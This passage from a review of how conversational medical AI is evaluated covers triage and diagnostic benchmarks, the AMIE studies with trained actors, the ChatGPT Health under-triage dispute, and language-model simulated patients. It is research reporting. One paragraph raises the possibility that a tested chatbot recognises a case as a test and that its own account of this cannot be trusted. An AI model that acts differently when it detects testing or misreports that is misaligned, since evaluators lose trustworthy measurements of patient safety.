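An interviewer can miss a question, stop too early or hold on to its first impression, and final accuracy does not show which of these happened. In DIPSY, five models interviewed 345 simulated patients with 23 psychiatric disorders. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 75.9% correctly in an average of 8.4 turns, GPT 5.4 diagnosed 73.9% in 15.1 turns, and Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed 71.1% in 7.3. These three had collected only 67 to 73% of the evidence needed to support the disorder they named, so they stopped too early even if the diagnosis was right. The evidence needed includes how long the symptoms have lasted and how much they disrupt daily life.

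Longer interviews are not necessarily better. Llama 3.3 70B used 19.4 of its 20 turns but correctly diagnosed only 41.4% of patients. Interview length also depended on the model that played the patient and judged the interview. When Shin and colleagues replaced it, GPT 5.4 needed only 10.6 turns, and its accuracy fell behind Gemini 3.8 Flash's. DIPSY has no static version either, so its results measure the quality of interviews but don't show how much accuracy a system loses when it has to ask for information.

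Ending an interview early is more dangerous when the patient needs a specialist. In GPAGENTBENCH-2K, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, and the shortest episodes, at 5.6 turns, but it failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Chen and colleagues describe its decisions as premature. Short interviews cannot fully explain missed referrals, however, because DoctorAgent-RL, a small model trained to interview patients, took 9.4 turns, spent more than a third of them repeating questions, and missed 89.1% of the necessary referrals.

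In their September 2026 study of emergency triage, Srirag and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on the patient's first complaint. A nurse had asked the questions, so the models weren't responsible for any that were missed. The researchers scored agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the full hospital record. They all did worse with the conversations, and their scores barely improved after the first four turns, in which the patient explains why they have come. Deleting those four turns changed the results at every later point, while deleting later turns had almost no effect.

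A model that behaved this way with the woman at the kettle would favour migraine based on her bad headache and history of migraine, and would still favour it after she described the sudden onset.

The later turns did contain useful evidence. Srirag and colleagues gave 50 of the conversations to three expert clinicians and let both clinicians and models wait for more information before deciding. The clinicians generally waited longer, and each scored above 0.88, while the best model scored 0.295. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, but the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct urgency level less probability as the conversation went on. Extended reasoning helped only one small model, and only slightly. The conversations were generated from cases with a known urgency level, which may have made the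 right answer more obvious than it would be in a real emergency department, but the models had the same advantage.

Fixation may depend on the task. *ClinVerse* (2026), which simulates whole consultations, found that models collected most of their information in the early turns, but their diagnoses usually kept converging afterwards. It attributes some of the later changes to models revising their hypotheses in response to evidence.

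### What the case description gives away

People who already know the diagnosis write most exam vignettes. They include the facts that point to it, leave out most irrelevant details, and use medical wording. In Harvard Medical School's account of CRAFT-MD, Johri points out that exam questions often contain "medical terminology or buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process". Patients describe their histories less neatly, and *MTDiag* (2026) lists errors of comprehension, recall and expression among the ways they misreport them.

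*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) measured this advantage by having models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 hospital cases. The models were right about 15 percentage points more often with a benchmark-style summary than with a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. With the history from the discharge summary, the advantage was about 20 points. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left these gaps unchanged, so the advantage presumably comes from the writer's choice of facts.

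Turning a vignette into a conversation does not solve this problem. A simulator built from an exam vignette has mostly relevant facts to give, so a detailed answer probably contains a clue, and "I'm not sure" is a sign to try something else. A real patient with a headache may also talk at length about a sore knee, a new pillow or the weather, so a detailed answer is a less reliable sign that the interviewer has found a clue.

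The hindsight study also tested six interactive agents, which could order up to eight examinations. They did better with the benchmark-style texts too, but their ranking stayed the same. Cases written with hindsight may therefore be good enough for choosing between systems, but may overstate how well those systems would do with patients who have just arrived.

### Separating asking from reasoning

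An interactive score also combines two skills, gathering information and reasoning from it. An interviewer may miss a haemorrhage because it never asks how the headache began, or because it asks, is told "within a minute" and still diagnoses migraine. These faults need different fixes. To distinguish them, a tester can give a strong and a weak reasoner the same fixed history, then have each conduct its own interview. CRAFT-MD's results with answer options can be arranged to make this comparison.

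| | Fixed history (full vignette) | Own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the stronger reasoner | 82.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5, the weaker reasoner | 65.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4's lead | 16.3 points | 16.0 points |

With the fixed history, neither model asks questions, so GPT-4's 16.3-point lead reflects reasoning alone. Its lead is almost the same when both models ask their own questions. If GPT-4 asked better questions, its lead should have grown, so on this measure its higher score in conversation is not evidence that it does.

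The result is less clear in proportional terms. Without answer options, GPT-4 kept 54% of its vignette score in conversation and GPT-3.5 kept 45%, so GPT-4 was modestly better at asking questions by this measure. The vignette is also an imperfect fixed history because it includes findings that no interview would produce.

A better test would have each model interview the same patients and then diagnose from both sets of transcripts. In an invented example, models A and B each get 60% of diagnoses right from their own interviews, but A gets 75% from B's transcripts and B gets only 45% from A's. A scores 15 points higher than B on either set of transcripts, so A is the better reasoner. Both models score 15 points higher when they use B's transcripts, so B is the better questioner. A's weaker questioning and B's weaker reasoning had led to equal scores, and a system in which B asks and A diagnoses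 would get 75%, better than either model alone.

Even exchanging transcripts isolates only the reasoning done after the interview. The reasoning done during the interview remains mixed up with the skill of asking, because good questions depend on good hypotheses, and poor reasoning halfway through leads to poor questions later.

The 2026 studies differ on which skill most limits performance. *Hx2Dx* reports that interactive performance depends mainly on the ability to ask questions that discriminate between competing diagnoses. In Srirag and colleagues' study, somebody else had asked the questions, and the models still failed to use the answers. Both findings may be right, since one study concerns difficult diagnoses and the other urgency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the first finding in triage as well. Two critical care clinicians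 rated two patient-facing triage tools on 13 qualities, and both tools scored lowest on whether they had asked enough questions.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A static test can also make a system look worse than it is, if asking questions would have helped it. This possibility is central to a dispute over ChatGPT Health, a health assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported that it had under-triaged more than half of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 cases, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each using medical societies' guidelines. The researchers presented each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the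 symptoms.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) blamed much of the result on the test's format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters using only the information in a single message, and it could not ask questions. For their first experiment, they wrote 17 cases and tested five other models. In an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. An early version of their paper concluded that natural interaction rescued the models' performance.

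The critics withdrew that general claim after repeating the test with the original 60 cases and six models. Accuracy was 81.8% in the original format and 78.7% when they rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. But they found that the headline figure depended on four vignettes about asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health had given 33 answers out of 64 that were not urgent enough, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers for the critics did not agree that the patients in the asthma cases needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

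On those four vignettes, the six models' under-triage rate changed with the format:

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original restrictions | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

All the free-text "misses" were answers that the graders, which were also language models, had placed in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In ketoacidosis cases without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A grader had to assign each of these answers a single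 letter before the patient could reply.

This criticism shows that the 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, but not that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate changes in a model's advice from changes in how graders score it.

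Results also differ between systems when the format stays the same. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on the same respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a system designed for physicians tended towards caution, so structured tests do not push every system towards under-triage.

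Neither side in the dispute let a model ask a question and receive an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call such a test the most important missing experiment in the field. They propose letting the model ask questions while the tester replies from a script written in advance. Every system would then get the same answer to the same question, with no language model improvising the patient's replies. But the script would cover only the questions its writers had anticipated.

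## Trained actors as patients

An actor who has learned a case can handle an odd question or a misunderstanding, which a list of scripted replies cannot. Medical schools have employed such actors for sixty years, and the best-known evidence that an AI interviewer can match doctors comes from consultations with them. Actors allow a fairly even comparison between AI and doctors, but they are a less reliable guide to how either would perform with sick people.

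### The structured clinical examination

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, taught an artist's model to play a woman with multiple sclerosis so that he could assess all his students on the same patient. He and Stephen Abrahamson described the method in *The programmed patient* (1964). Examiners then usually watched a student with whichever patient was available on the ward, so the mark depended partly on luck. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues at Dundee built a whole examination around standard tasks and called it the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE.

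Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) explain the usual format in the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Students move between stations, often 8 to 12, each with a task and a time limit. At a history-taking station, they question an actor who has learned a script, while an examiner marks them against a checklist written in advance. For the woman with the kettle, the script would include that her pain peaked within a minute, and the student would earn a mark for asking about it.

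Trained actors present the same case to every interviewer, so differences in scores are not due to some interviewers having easier patients. Each case has an agreed diagnosis, so evaluators don't have to wait weeks for one that may never be confirmed. Dangerous mistakes, such as telling a patient with a haemorrhage to lie down, harm no one because the actor does not have the condition.

### AMIE against doctors

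Tu and colleagues at Google adapted the OSCE to compare AMIE with primary care doctors. In their randomised crossover design, an actor played each case twice, once to AMIE and once to a doctor, in random order. The 159 cases came from India, Canada and the United Kingdom. The study involved 20 actors and 20 doctors, and the doctors had a median of seven years' experience since finishing their training. Each interview took place by live text chat and lasted up to 20 minutes. The actors did not know which interviewer they had, and both AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

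After each consultation, the interviewer ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed tests, treatment and follow-up. Three specialists graded the transcript and the proposals without knowing which interviewer had produced them. They checked the diagnoses against the answer key and rated the interviewer on 32 scales, many of them adapted from criteria for assessing doctors. The actors rated the interviewer on 26 scales of their own, such as politeness and whether the interviewer had put them at ease.

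AMIE named the correct diagnosis more often than the doctors, whether the specialists counted only its first choice or its first ten. Counting all ten favors AMIE, since the doctors listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, but list length cannot explain its lead on the first choice. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of their 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of their 26. The specialists found no significant difference in whether the interviewer made things up or in whether it gave appropriate advice about escalating care, which is the scale most relevant to whether a patient with an emergency would reach hospital.

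Tu and colleagues also did half of the transcript exchange that would separate asking from reasoning. They had AMIE diagnose from the doctors' transcripts, but did not have the doctors diagnose from AMIE's. AMIE was about as accurate with the doctors' transcripts as with its own, and they concluded that it was roughly equal to the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it. Another Google language model graded this comparison, and by its grades AMIE's lead over the doctors was significant only when at least the first four diagnoses counted.

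Google's later studies still used actors but made the consultations more elaborate. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors uploaded skin photographs, heart tracings and laboratory results. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) added a supervising doctor and compared AMIE with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked under the same restrictions.

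*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from one consultation to three. Twenty-one doctors and 21 actors worked through 100 cases, with at least a day between visits. Each case kept the same actor and doctor throughout. Between visits, the patient's symptoms changed, test results arrived, and treatments worked or failed. AMIE and the doctors could both consult 627 clinical guidelines.

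In that preprint, specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate at 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the doctors. The difference was no longer significant at the second and third visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough to act on more often than the doctors' (94% versus 67% at the first visit). *Nature* published the study in 2026, and a summary from Nature Asia (2026) reports that AMIE matched the doctors at reasoning about management and followed guidelines more closely. A referee asked in the peer reviews published with the paper whether the test was fair, because the guidelines appeared to be British and the doctors practised in India and Canada.

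### From actors to patients

If actors make the task easier, accuracy figures will be too high. The comparison with doctors will still be fair unless the task is easier for AMIE alone.

An actor can disclose only what the script contains or what the actor invents. The script will cover the usual questions, but an interviewer that pursues an unusual but sensible idea may get an improvised "no". This probably favours AMIE over doctors, who formed their habits on real patients. AMIE learned to interview partly by practising on thousands of simulated patients generated from written vignettes, so it is likely to ask questions that a written case covers. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that these simulated patients lacked the full range of real backgrounds, personalities and motives, but a study with no real patients cannot show how much this mattered.

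Actors also know which of their symptoms are important. Those in the first AMIE study were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who would recognise a thunderclap headache from the script. When asked to describe the pain, they may well mention how fast it came on, which the woman with the kettle left out because she did not know it mattered. According to the study's supplement, actors may have described symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than patients would.

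If actors volunteer the important facts, good questioning makes little difference to the result, and the better reasoner wins. The findings of Tu and colleagues fit this pattern. AMIE and the doctors gathered equally useful information, AMIE got most of what it needed for an accurate list of diagnoses in the first ten turns, and its advantage lay in reasoning. AMIE and the doctors may be equally good at gathering information, or the actors may have been too helpful to reveal a difference. Helpful actors favour AMIE if doctors are better at drawing out a confused patient, and hide part of AMIE's lead if AMIE is better at it.

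An actor has no illness to fear and no reason to hide anything. Real patients may play down their drinking, or avoid mentioning a lump because they dread the diagnosis. In their study of AMIE in a Boston clinic, Brodeur and colleagues note that actors do not fully capture patients' anxiety or the varied ways they communicate. Testing with actors probably helps AMIE if doctors are better at noticing and calming fear, but some real patients might admit things more readily to a machine than to a doctor.

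Liévin and colleagues partly answered this objection by writing cases in which the patient does not share everything truthfully. But the scriptwriter still decides what the patient hides and which question will reveal it. A real patient who is ashamed may keep denying something however well the interviewer asks.

The actors also did not know who or what was interviewing them, whereas users of a real product would know they were talking to software. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that patients who believe they are talking to a chatbot describe their symptoms less well. Blinding the actors made the comparison fair, but it probably gave AMIE better answers than it would get in real use.

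The actors' high ratings for bedside manner are also hard to generalize to real patients. Being ill may change how a person experiences a consultation, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that this applies more to feeling at ease than to judging the interviewer's politeness. They also suggest that AMIE's replies, which were much longer than the doctors', may have made it seem to put in more effort.

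OSCE cases usually have a clear diagnosis because examiners need something to mark. In the first AMIE study, only ten of the 159 cases were designed mainly to have no new worrying diagnosis, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. Clear cases raise everyone's accuracy, and they favour an interviewer that is quick to suspect disease, because few of them can expose a false alarm. Tu and colleagues call this an important limitation. AMIE also did better on those ten cases, but the difference was not significant with so few.

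A referee of the *Nature* paper called an example case of phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that raises blood pressure, contrived, saying that the disease is not usually so obvious. After the referee asked repeatedly to see the other cases, Google's researchers agreed to release all 120, including 20 they had used for development, so other researchers can check how typical the cases are.

Using actors also limits the choice of cases. Nagda and colleagues included only conditions that an actor can portray, which ruled out rashes, and they left out children. By then AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, and they suggest that scores on such cases may be approaching a ceiling, near which a test can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones.

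### The typing handicap

Doctors rarely take a history by live text chat, so the format of the early studies favoured AMIE. Tu and colleagues admitted this and warned that their results did not represent ordinary telemedicine. The doctors had only two practice sessions before the study began.

Nagda and colleagues tested the objection directly. In a pilot with 20 cases, actors consulted AMIE and doctors by text, voice and video, and a language model marked each consultation against a checklist for that case.

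| | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, history-taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, history-taking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Doctors, whole consultation | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE, whole consultation | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |

*Average share of checklist points earned in the pilot by Nagda and colleagues.*

Typing put the doctors at a large disadvantage. AMIE outscored them on history-taking by 21 points in text, but by less than one point when the doctors could speak. With 20 cases, the margins of error are roughly ten points either way, so either side could have a real lead when the doctors speak. Still, the pilot is good reason to distrust the size of AMIE's advantage in any text-only study.

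The main study used 100 new cases, with 15 actors and 10 doctors on video, and human doctors marked the results. AMIE still earned more of the points than the doctors, 83% to 68%. Its lead was smaller on history-taking alone, at 86% to 78%. Its largest lead was in observing and examining the patient, at 74% to 47%, because the doctors often kept asking questions instead of having the patient perform a movement on camera. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%, but the difference was not significant when the first three diagnoses were counted.

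Having to type therefore explains part of the doctors' earlier deficit against AMIE, but not all. The video study put them at a smaller disadvantage because they had to turn their cameras off to match AMIE, which had no face. Its blinding was also weak because AMIE could be identified by its synthetic voice. Google or its parent company funded both studies, and no outside team could repeat them without access to the system.

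### Actors who arrive unannounced

Everyone in an OSCE knows that it is an examination. To learn what doctors do on an ordinary day, researchers send actors into clinics without saying when. The doctors usually agree that an actor may visit in the coming months. The actor books an appointment under a false name, presents the case and fills in a checklist straight after leaving. Researchers later ask the doctors whether they suspected anyone.

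In *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015) sent 17 actors on 250 visits to 100 practitioners in Delhi, most of whom had no conventional medical degree. The practitioners detected about 5% of the actors as fake patients and managed 21% of the visits correctly. Sixty-nine of them also worked through one of the cases as a vignette, and 73% ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test for suspected tuberculosis. Only 10% did so when an actor presented the case, so many of them knew what to do but did not do it.

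The gap is not universal. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000) used vignettes, unannounced actors and medical records to assess doctors at two American clinics. The doctors took 76% of the recommended steps with the actors and 71% on the vignettes, so the vignettes slightly understated what they did in practice. Their notes recorded only 66% of the recommended steps.

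Unannounced actors can also show whether doctors follow up on clues. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues had actors drop clues during visits to 111 American doctors. For example, a patient with worsening asthma might mention losing a job, and a doctor who asked about it would learn that the patient could no longer afford the usual inhaler. The doctors made an appropriate plan in 73% of straightforward visits, but in only 22% of those where the right plan depended on the patient's circumstances, in many cases because they had not asked about those circumstances.

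These findings complicate the comparison between AMIE and doctors. The doctors in Google's studies knew that specialists would grade them, which may have made them more careful than usual, as in Delhi. They also knew that the patient was pretending, which may have made them less careful. The *Nature* referee read a consultation in which a study doctor jumped to rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions, and doubted that a real doctor would behave like that. The referee showed it to other physicians, who shared the concern. Unannounced actors would give a better baseline for human performance than an announced test does.

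### Sending actors to a chatbot

Researchers could test a deployed chatbot in the same way, and in some ways more easily. An actor can type from home and needs no disguise. Testers can also repeat a case as often as they like if the chatbot keeps no memory between accounts, whereas a doctor would notice the same patient coming back with the same headache. Repetition matters because a language model's replies vary. If a chatbot mishandled the kettle case one time in 20, a single visit would probably miss the fault, but 60 visits would have a 95% chance of catching it.

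Such a test would examine the product that patients use, with its current model, hidden instructions and safety filters, instead of a version prepared for research. Even an informal trial can reveal problems that ratings do not. The *Nature* referee who was given access to AMIE found it so slow that finishing a case was difficult, and found that it asked a great many questions, like a medical student, instead of a few discriminating ones. That was one person's impression, but patients who gave up halfway would get no advice.

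To test a chatbot connected to medical records, testers would need a convincing false record for each actor. If the chatbot passes patients on to nurses or ambulance services, the actors would take up time that sick people need, so the provider would have to agree to the test and arrange a way to stop each case before it went too far. The provider would also have to keep the invented cases out of its safety statistics. The model might identify a neatly worded case as a test, and testers could not rely on its answer if they asked afterwards whether it had identified it as one.

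Software also changes faster than doctors do. A result obtained with actors applies only to the version tested, so a provider would have to repeat the test after each major update. During peer review of the disease management study, Google's researchers reran the consultations with simulated patients, and a newer general-purpose Gemini model without AMIE's special design outscored the version of AMIE that the actors had met. Repeating tests with actors would be slow and expensive. The first AMIE study alone needed 318 consultations of up to 20 minutes each, or up to 106 hours of acting before any rating, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* describes actors as costly and slow to recruit and train.

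Using unannounced actors makes the interviewer behave more naturally, but it doesn't make the actor behave more like a real patient. The actor has still read the script and knows that it matters how quickly the headache came on. A chatbot could pass every such test and still fail a real patient at home who doesn't know which details to mention.

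## Language models as patients

An actor who has read the script knows which symptoms matter. A tester can instead instruct a language model to play the patient and mention a symptom only when asked. A simulated consultation can take about three minutes, and nobody has to recruit or train an actor. But the model's answers come from its instructions and training text rather than from an illness, so they may differ systematically from what patients would say.

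### Building a simulated patient

*PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of patients arriving at an emergency department. Other researchers have since reused it. Like most later designs, it has a case profile, a persona, rules about what to disclose, and checks against invented facts.

The profiles come from MIMIC, the Boston hospital records. Kyung and colleagues took details such as age, medicines and pain score from the hospital's tables, and had a language model extract symptoms, past illnesses and habits from the discharge notes. Each of the 170 profiles has 24 items. Where the notes left out a patient's job, exercise or living situation, the model filled in something plausible.

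Their selection made the cases more clear-cut than those in a real emergency department. Every patient had just one of five diagnoses: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary infection, blocked intestine or stroke. The researchers dropped records that mentioned slurred speech or loss of language, although both are common signs of stroke. They also had a model rate how well each profile fitted its diagnosis and discarded the poor fits, which probably removed some of the atypical patients whom interviewers are most likely to misjudge. The hospital had admitted 164 of the 170 patients, so a triage system that sent everyone to hospital would score very well.

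The persona determines how the patient behaves. PatientSim has six personalities (neutral, distrustful, impatient, overanxious, overly positive and verbose), three levels of English and two levels of memory for past illnesses, which makes 36 combinations. A 37th persona is a highly confused patient, who at first gives unrelated answers and becomes clearer as the doctor reassures them. For a patient with basic English, the instructions list words the patient does and doesn't understand, and tell the model to keep asking for a simpler question until it gets one.

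Thirteen further guidelines cover general behaviour. The model must use everyday language, reveal details gradually and never name the diagnosis. Kyung and colleagues still gave the model the diagnosis so that it could portray how ill the patient was. Most patients may use up to three short sentences per reply, and verbose ones up to eight.

Other designs control disclosure fact by fact. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) labels each fact in a psychiatric profile by whether the patient volunteers it, mentions it when the topic comes up, gives it only in reply to a direct question, or withholds it at first. In *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google method for training interviewers, a simulated woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if asked. Some blood pressure drugs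 cause this kind of swelling, so an interviewer that doesn't ask for the name may miss the cause. *ELICITED* (2026), a triage benchmark, also records the turn at which each fact emerged, so a tester can see whether the interviewer obtained the evidence for its answer or guessed.

An interviewer will eventually ask about something the profile doesn't cover. PatientSim lets the model make up a reasonable answer. In conversations with neutral patients, 39% of the sentences that conveyed information included something absent from the profile. Four clinicians rated such sentences 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility. But a plausible answer may not be the one the real patient would have given. Almost anyone with a headache could plausibly say "it came on gradually", for example. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) treats missing facts as unknown, so a patient whose profile doesn't mention allergies does not claim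 to have none.

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) checks each simulated patient's reply before the interviewer sees it. It splits the reply into medical claims and compares them with the patient's record and a large medical vocabulary. If the patient has high blood pressure but not diabetes, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes, but "I take my diabetes pill" is rewritten. Without a check, 24.2% of replies contained invented symptoms. A simpler check that relied on instructions alone reduced this to 17.8%, and the full check reduced it to 6.7%. The simulated patients' realism fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 on a five-point scale.

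### One question, two personas

Suppose a tester gives PatientSim the profile of the woman with the kettle, and an interviewer asks how her headache started. The invented replies below follow the instructions for two of the personalities. The overanxious patient says, "It hit me all at once while I was filling the kettle, and it's the worst pain of my life. Is it a bleed on the brain?" The overly positive patient says, "Oh, it started this morning when I was making tea. It's only a headache, I'm sure it'll pass."

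Neither reply contradicts the profile. The overanxious patient volunteers the decisive fact and even suggests the diagnosis. With the overly positive patient, the interviewer has to ask how long the pain took to reach its worst and must not take her cheerfulness as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Kyung and colleagues found large differences of this kind. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, question 108 simulated patients and list five possible diagnoses. Four clinicians questioned the same patients and listed up to three.

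| Patient's personality | GPT-4o-mini | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overanxious | 94% | 88% |
| Neutral | 71% | 83% |
| Overly positive | 38% | 69% |

*Share of PatientSim cases in which the list included the correct diagnosis, for three of the six personalities.*

The clinicians coped much better with patients who played down their symptoms. But each personality had only about 18 patients, with different illnesses, so some of the variation may come from the cases rather than the personalities. *PersonaChatBench* avoids this problem by giving each of its 200 cases five personas and a neutral version.

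Testing with only easy patients does not reveal this weakness. *MoBayes* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested partly with PatientSim, reports its main results for the cooperative neutral patient and puts results for difficult patients in an appendix. Even the difficult patients may be too easy, because PatientSim's personas change how patients talk and what they remember, but not how vaguely they describe their current symptoms. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out this gap and adds vagueness as a trait.

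### How simulated patients differ from people

Psychiatrists had noticed the main faults of simulated patients by 2023. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023), they found a simulated patient too calm and polite, too ready to describe its symptoms in detail, and inclined to talk like a diagnostic manual. Instructions to speak casually and resist some questions worked for only the first few exchanges, so the researchers had to keep repeating them. PatientSim's instructions likewise end with a reminder of the persona.

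Some models are poor at playing unpleasant patients. When Kyung and colleagues compared eight models as patients, Llama 3.3 scored 4 out of 4 for portraying distrust, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, scored 1.71. Kyung and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harmful replies may make them less likely to act hostile when playing patients.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compares ten models with patient actors by giving the models the questions that clinicians had asked the actors. The actors' replies averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 words and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. A 90-word reply can easily answer several questions that the interviewer hasn't asked. All ten models used fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors, and their replies stayed closer to the question. Actors may be more orderly than real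 patients, so the gap between these models and real patients could be wider.

*PSI-Bench* compares 14 simulators of depressed patients, made from seven models and two designs, with crowd-sourced and acted conversations. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of the human speakers' messages were still repetitive accounts of the problem. The simulated patients began moving towards insight and a more positive mood by about the third turn. They also varied less from one another than the human speakers did. The design of the simulator could matter more than the size of the model, so testers can't rely on a larger model to fix these faults. Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark's results on which simulated patients were more realistic. The benchmark covers counselling, but a patient who became reflective this early would also make history-taking easier.

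Simulated patients are too much alike, which a clinician cannot see from reading one transcript. *The Average Patient* (2026) measures this with questionnaires, including one that scores each of nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. It compares 17 models with real respondents who had the same total score, since two people with the same total can have quite different symptoms. Across eight questionnaires, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients. At the higher depression scores, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of their responses, whereas many real respondents lacked at least one.

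The paper explains the lack of variety with a limit from information theory. If Π is the persona given to the model and *X* is its set of answers, with *Xₖ* the answer to item *k*, then

*H*(*X*) ≤ *I*(Π; *X*) + Σₖ *H*(*Xₖ* | Π)

The left side is the entropy of the answers, which here measures how much simulated patients can differ. The first term on the right is the information the persona contributes to the answers, and the second is the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. An instruction that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits, and models answer individual questions with little randomness. Running such a simulator 10,000 times therefore produces many nearly identical versions of an average patient.

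People who are pretending do not make the same mistake. In one of the datasets, students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same scores. The models playing injured students did so at most 37% as often. Untrained people faking an illness may therefore know that most patients don't have every symptom on the list, which the models' answers don't reflect.

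Better profiles and disclosure rules help. Mohammadi and colleagues had two psychology experts interview two simulated versions of each of 30 psychiatric patients. One version received only the clinical case and an instruction to play the patient, while the other received a detailed character with facts labelled for disclosure. Both used GPT-5.6 Terra, and the experts did not know which version they were interviewing.

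| Fault flagged by the experts | Plain role-play | Detailed profile |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Disclosing too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Artificial expression | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The experts also named the intended diagnosis first in 29 of the 30 interviews with detailed profiles, compared with 24 for plain role-play. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the patients may have become more typical as well as more lifelike, because the model that wrote the profiles had the diagnosis and could add experiences to match it. The researchers acknowledge that this step can introduce clues.

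### Changing how the patient talks

Matos and colleagues began by analysing 2,053 conversations between real patients and a chatbot, and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately, so a tester can change how a patient talks while keeping the illness the same. For the woman with the kettle, the content would include pain that peaked within a minute. The emotion might be fear, the strategy might be to keep asking which painkiller to take, and the style might be short messages without punctuation.

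Fifteen people tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing if the two were equally common. The researchers used five personas to test how four language models judged urgency, and clinicians graded 1,164 cases. Communication style could significantly change the outcome.

This finding depends less on how realistic the simulator is than an accuracy score does. If two simulated patients have the same illness and differ only in manner, a large difference in the advice they get is a fault, provided that some real patients write in each way. Simulators are therefore well suited to finding faults, but less suited to estimating how often they would occur, because that depends on how many patients use each style and whether style is related to illness. For instance, frightened patients may be sicker on average. Most of the researchers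 work at Verily, which has its own health assistant.

In VeriSim, Mansouri and colleagues made the patients' answers harder to use in six ways, including poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, distress and rambling. They gave each of 300 patients two of these problems, at mild to fairly severe levels. Each of seven models questioned every patient twice, once with the problems and once without.

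| Interviewer | Clear answers | Noisy answers | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 |

*Correct diagnoses in VeriSim, for four of the seven models.*

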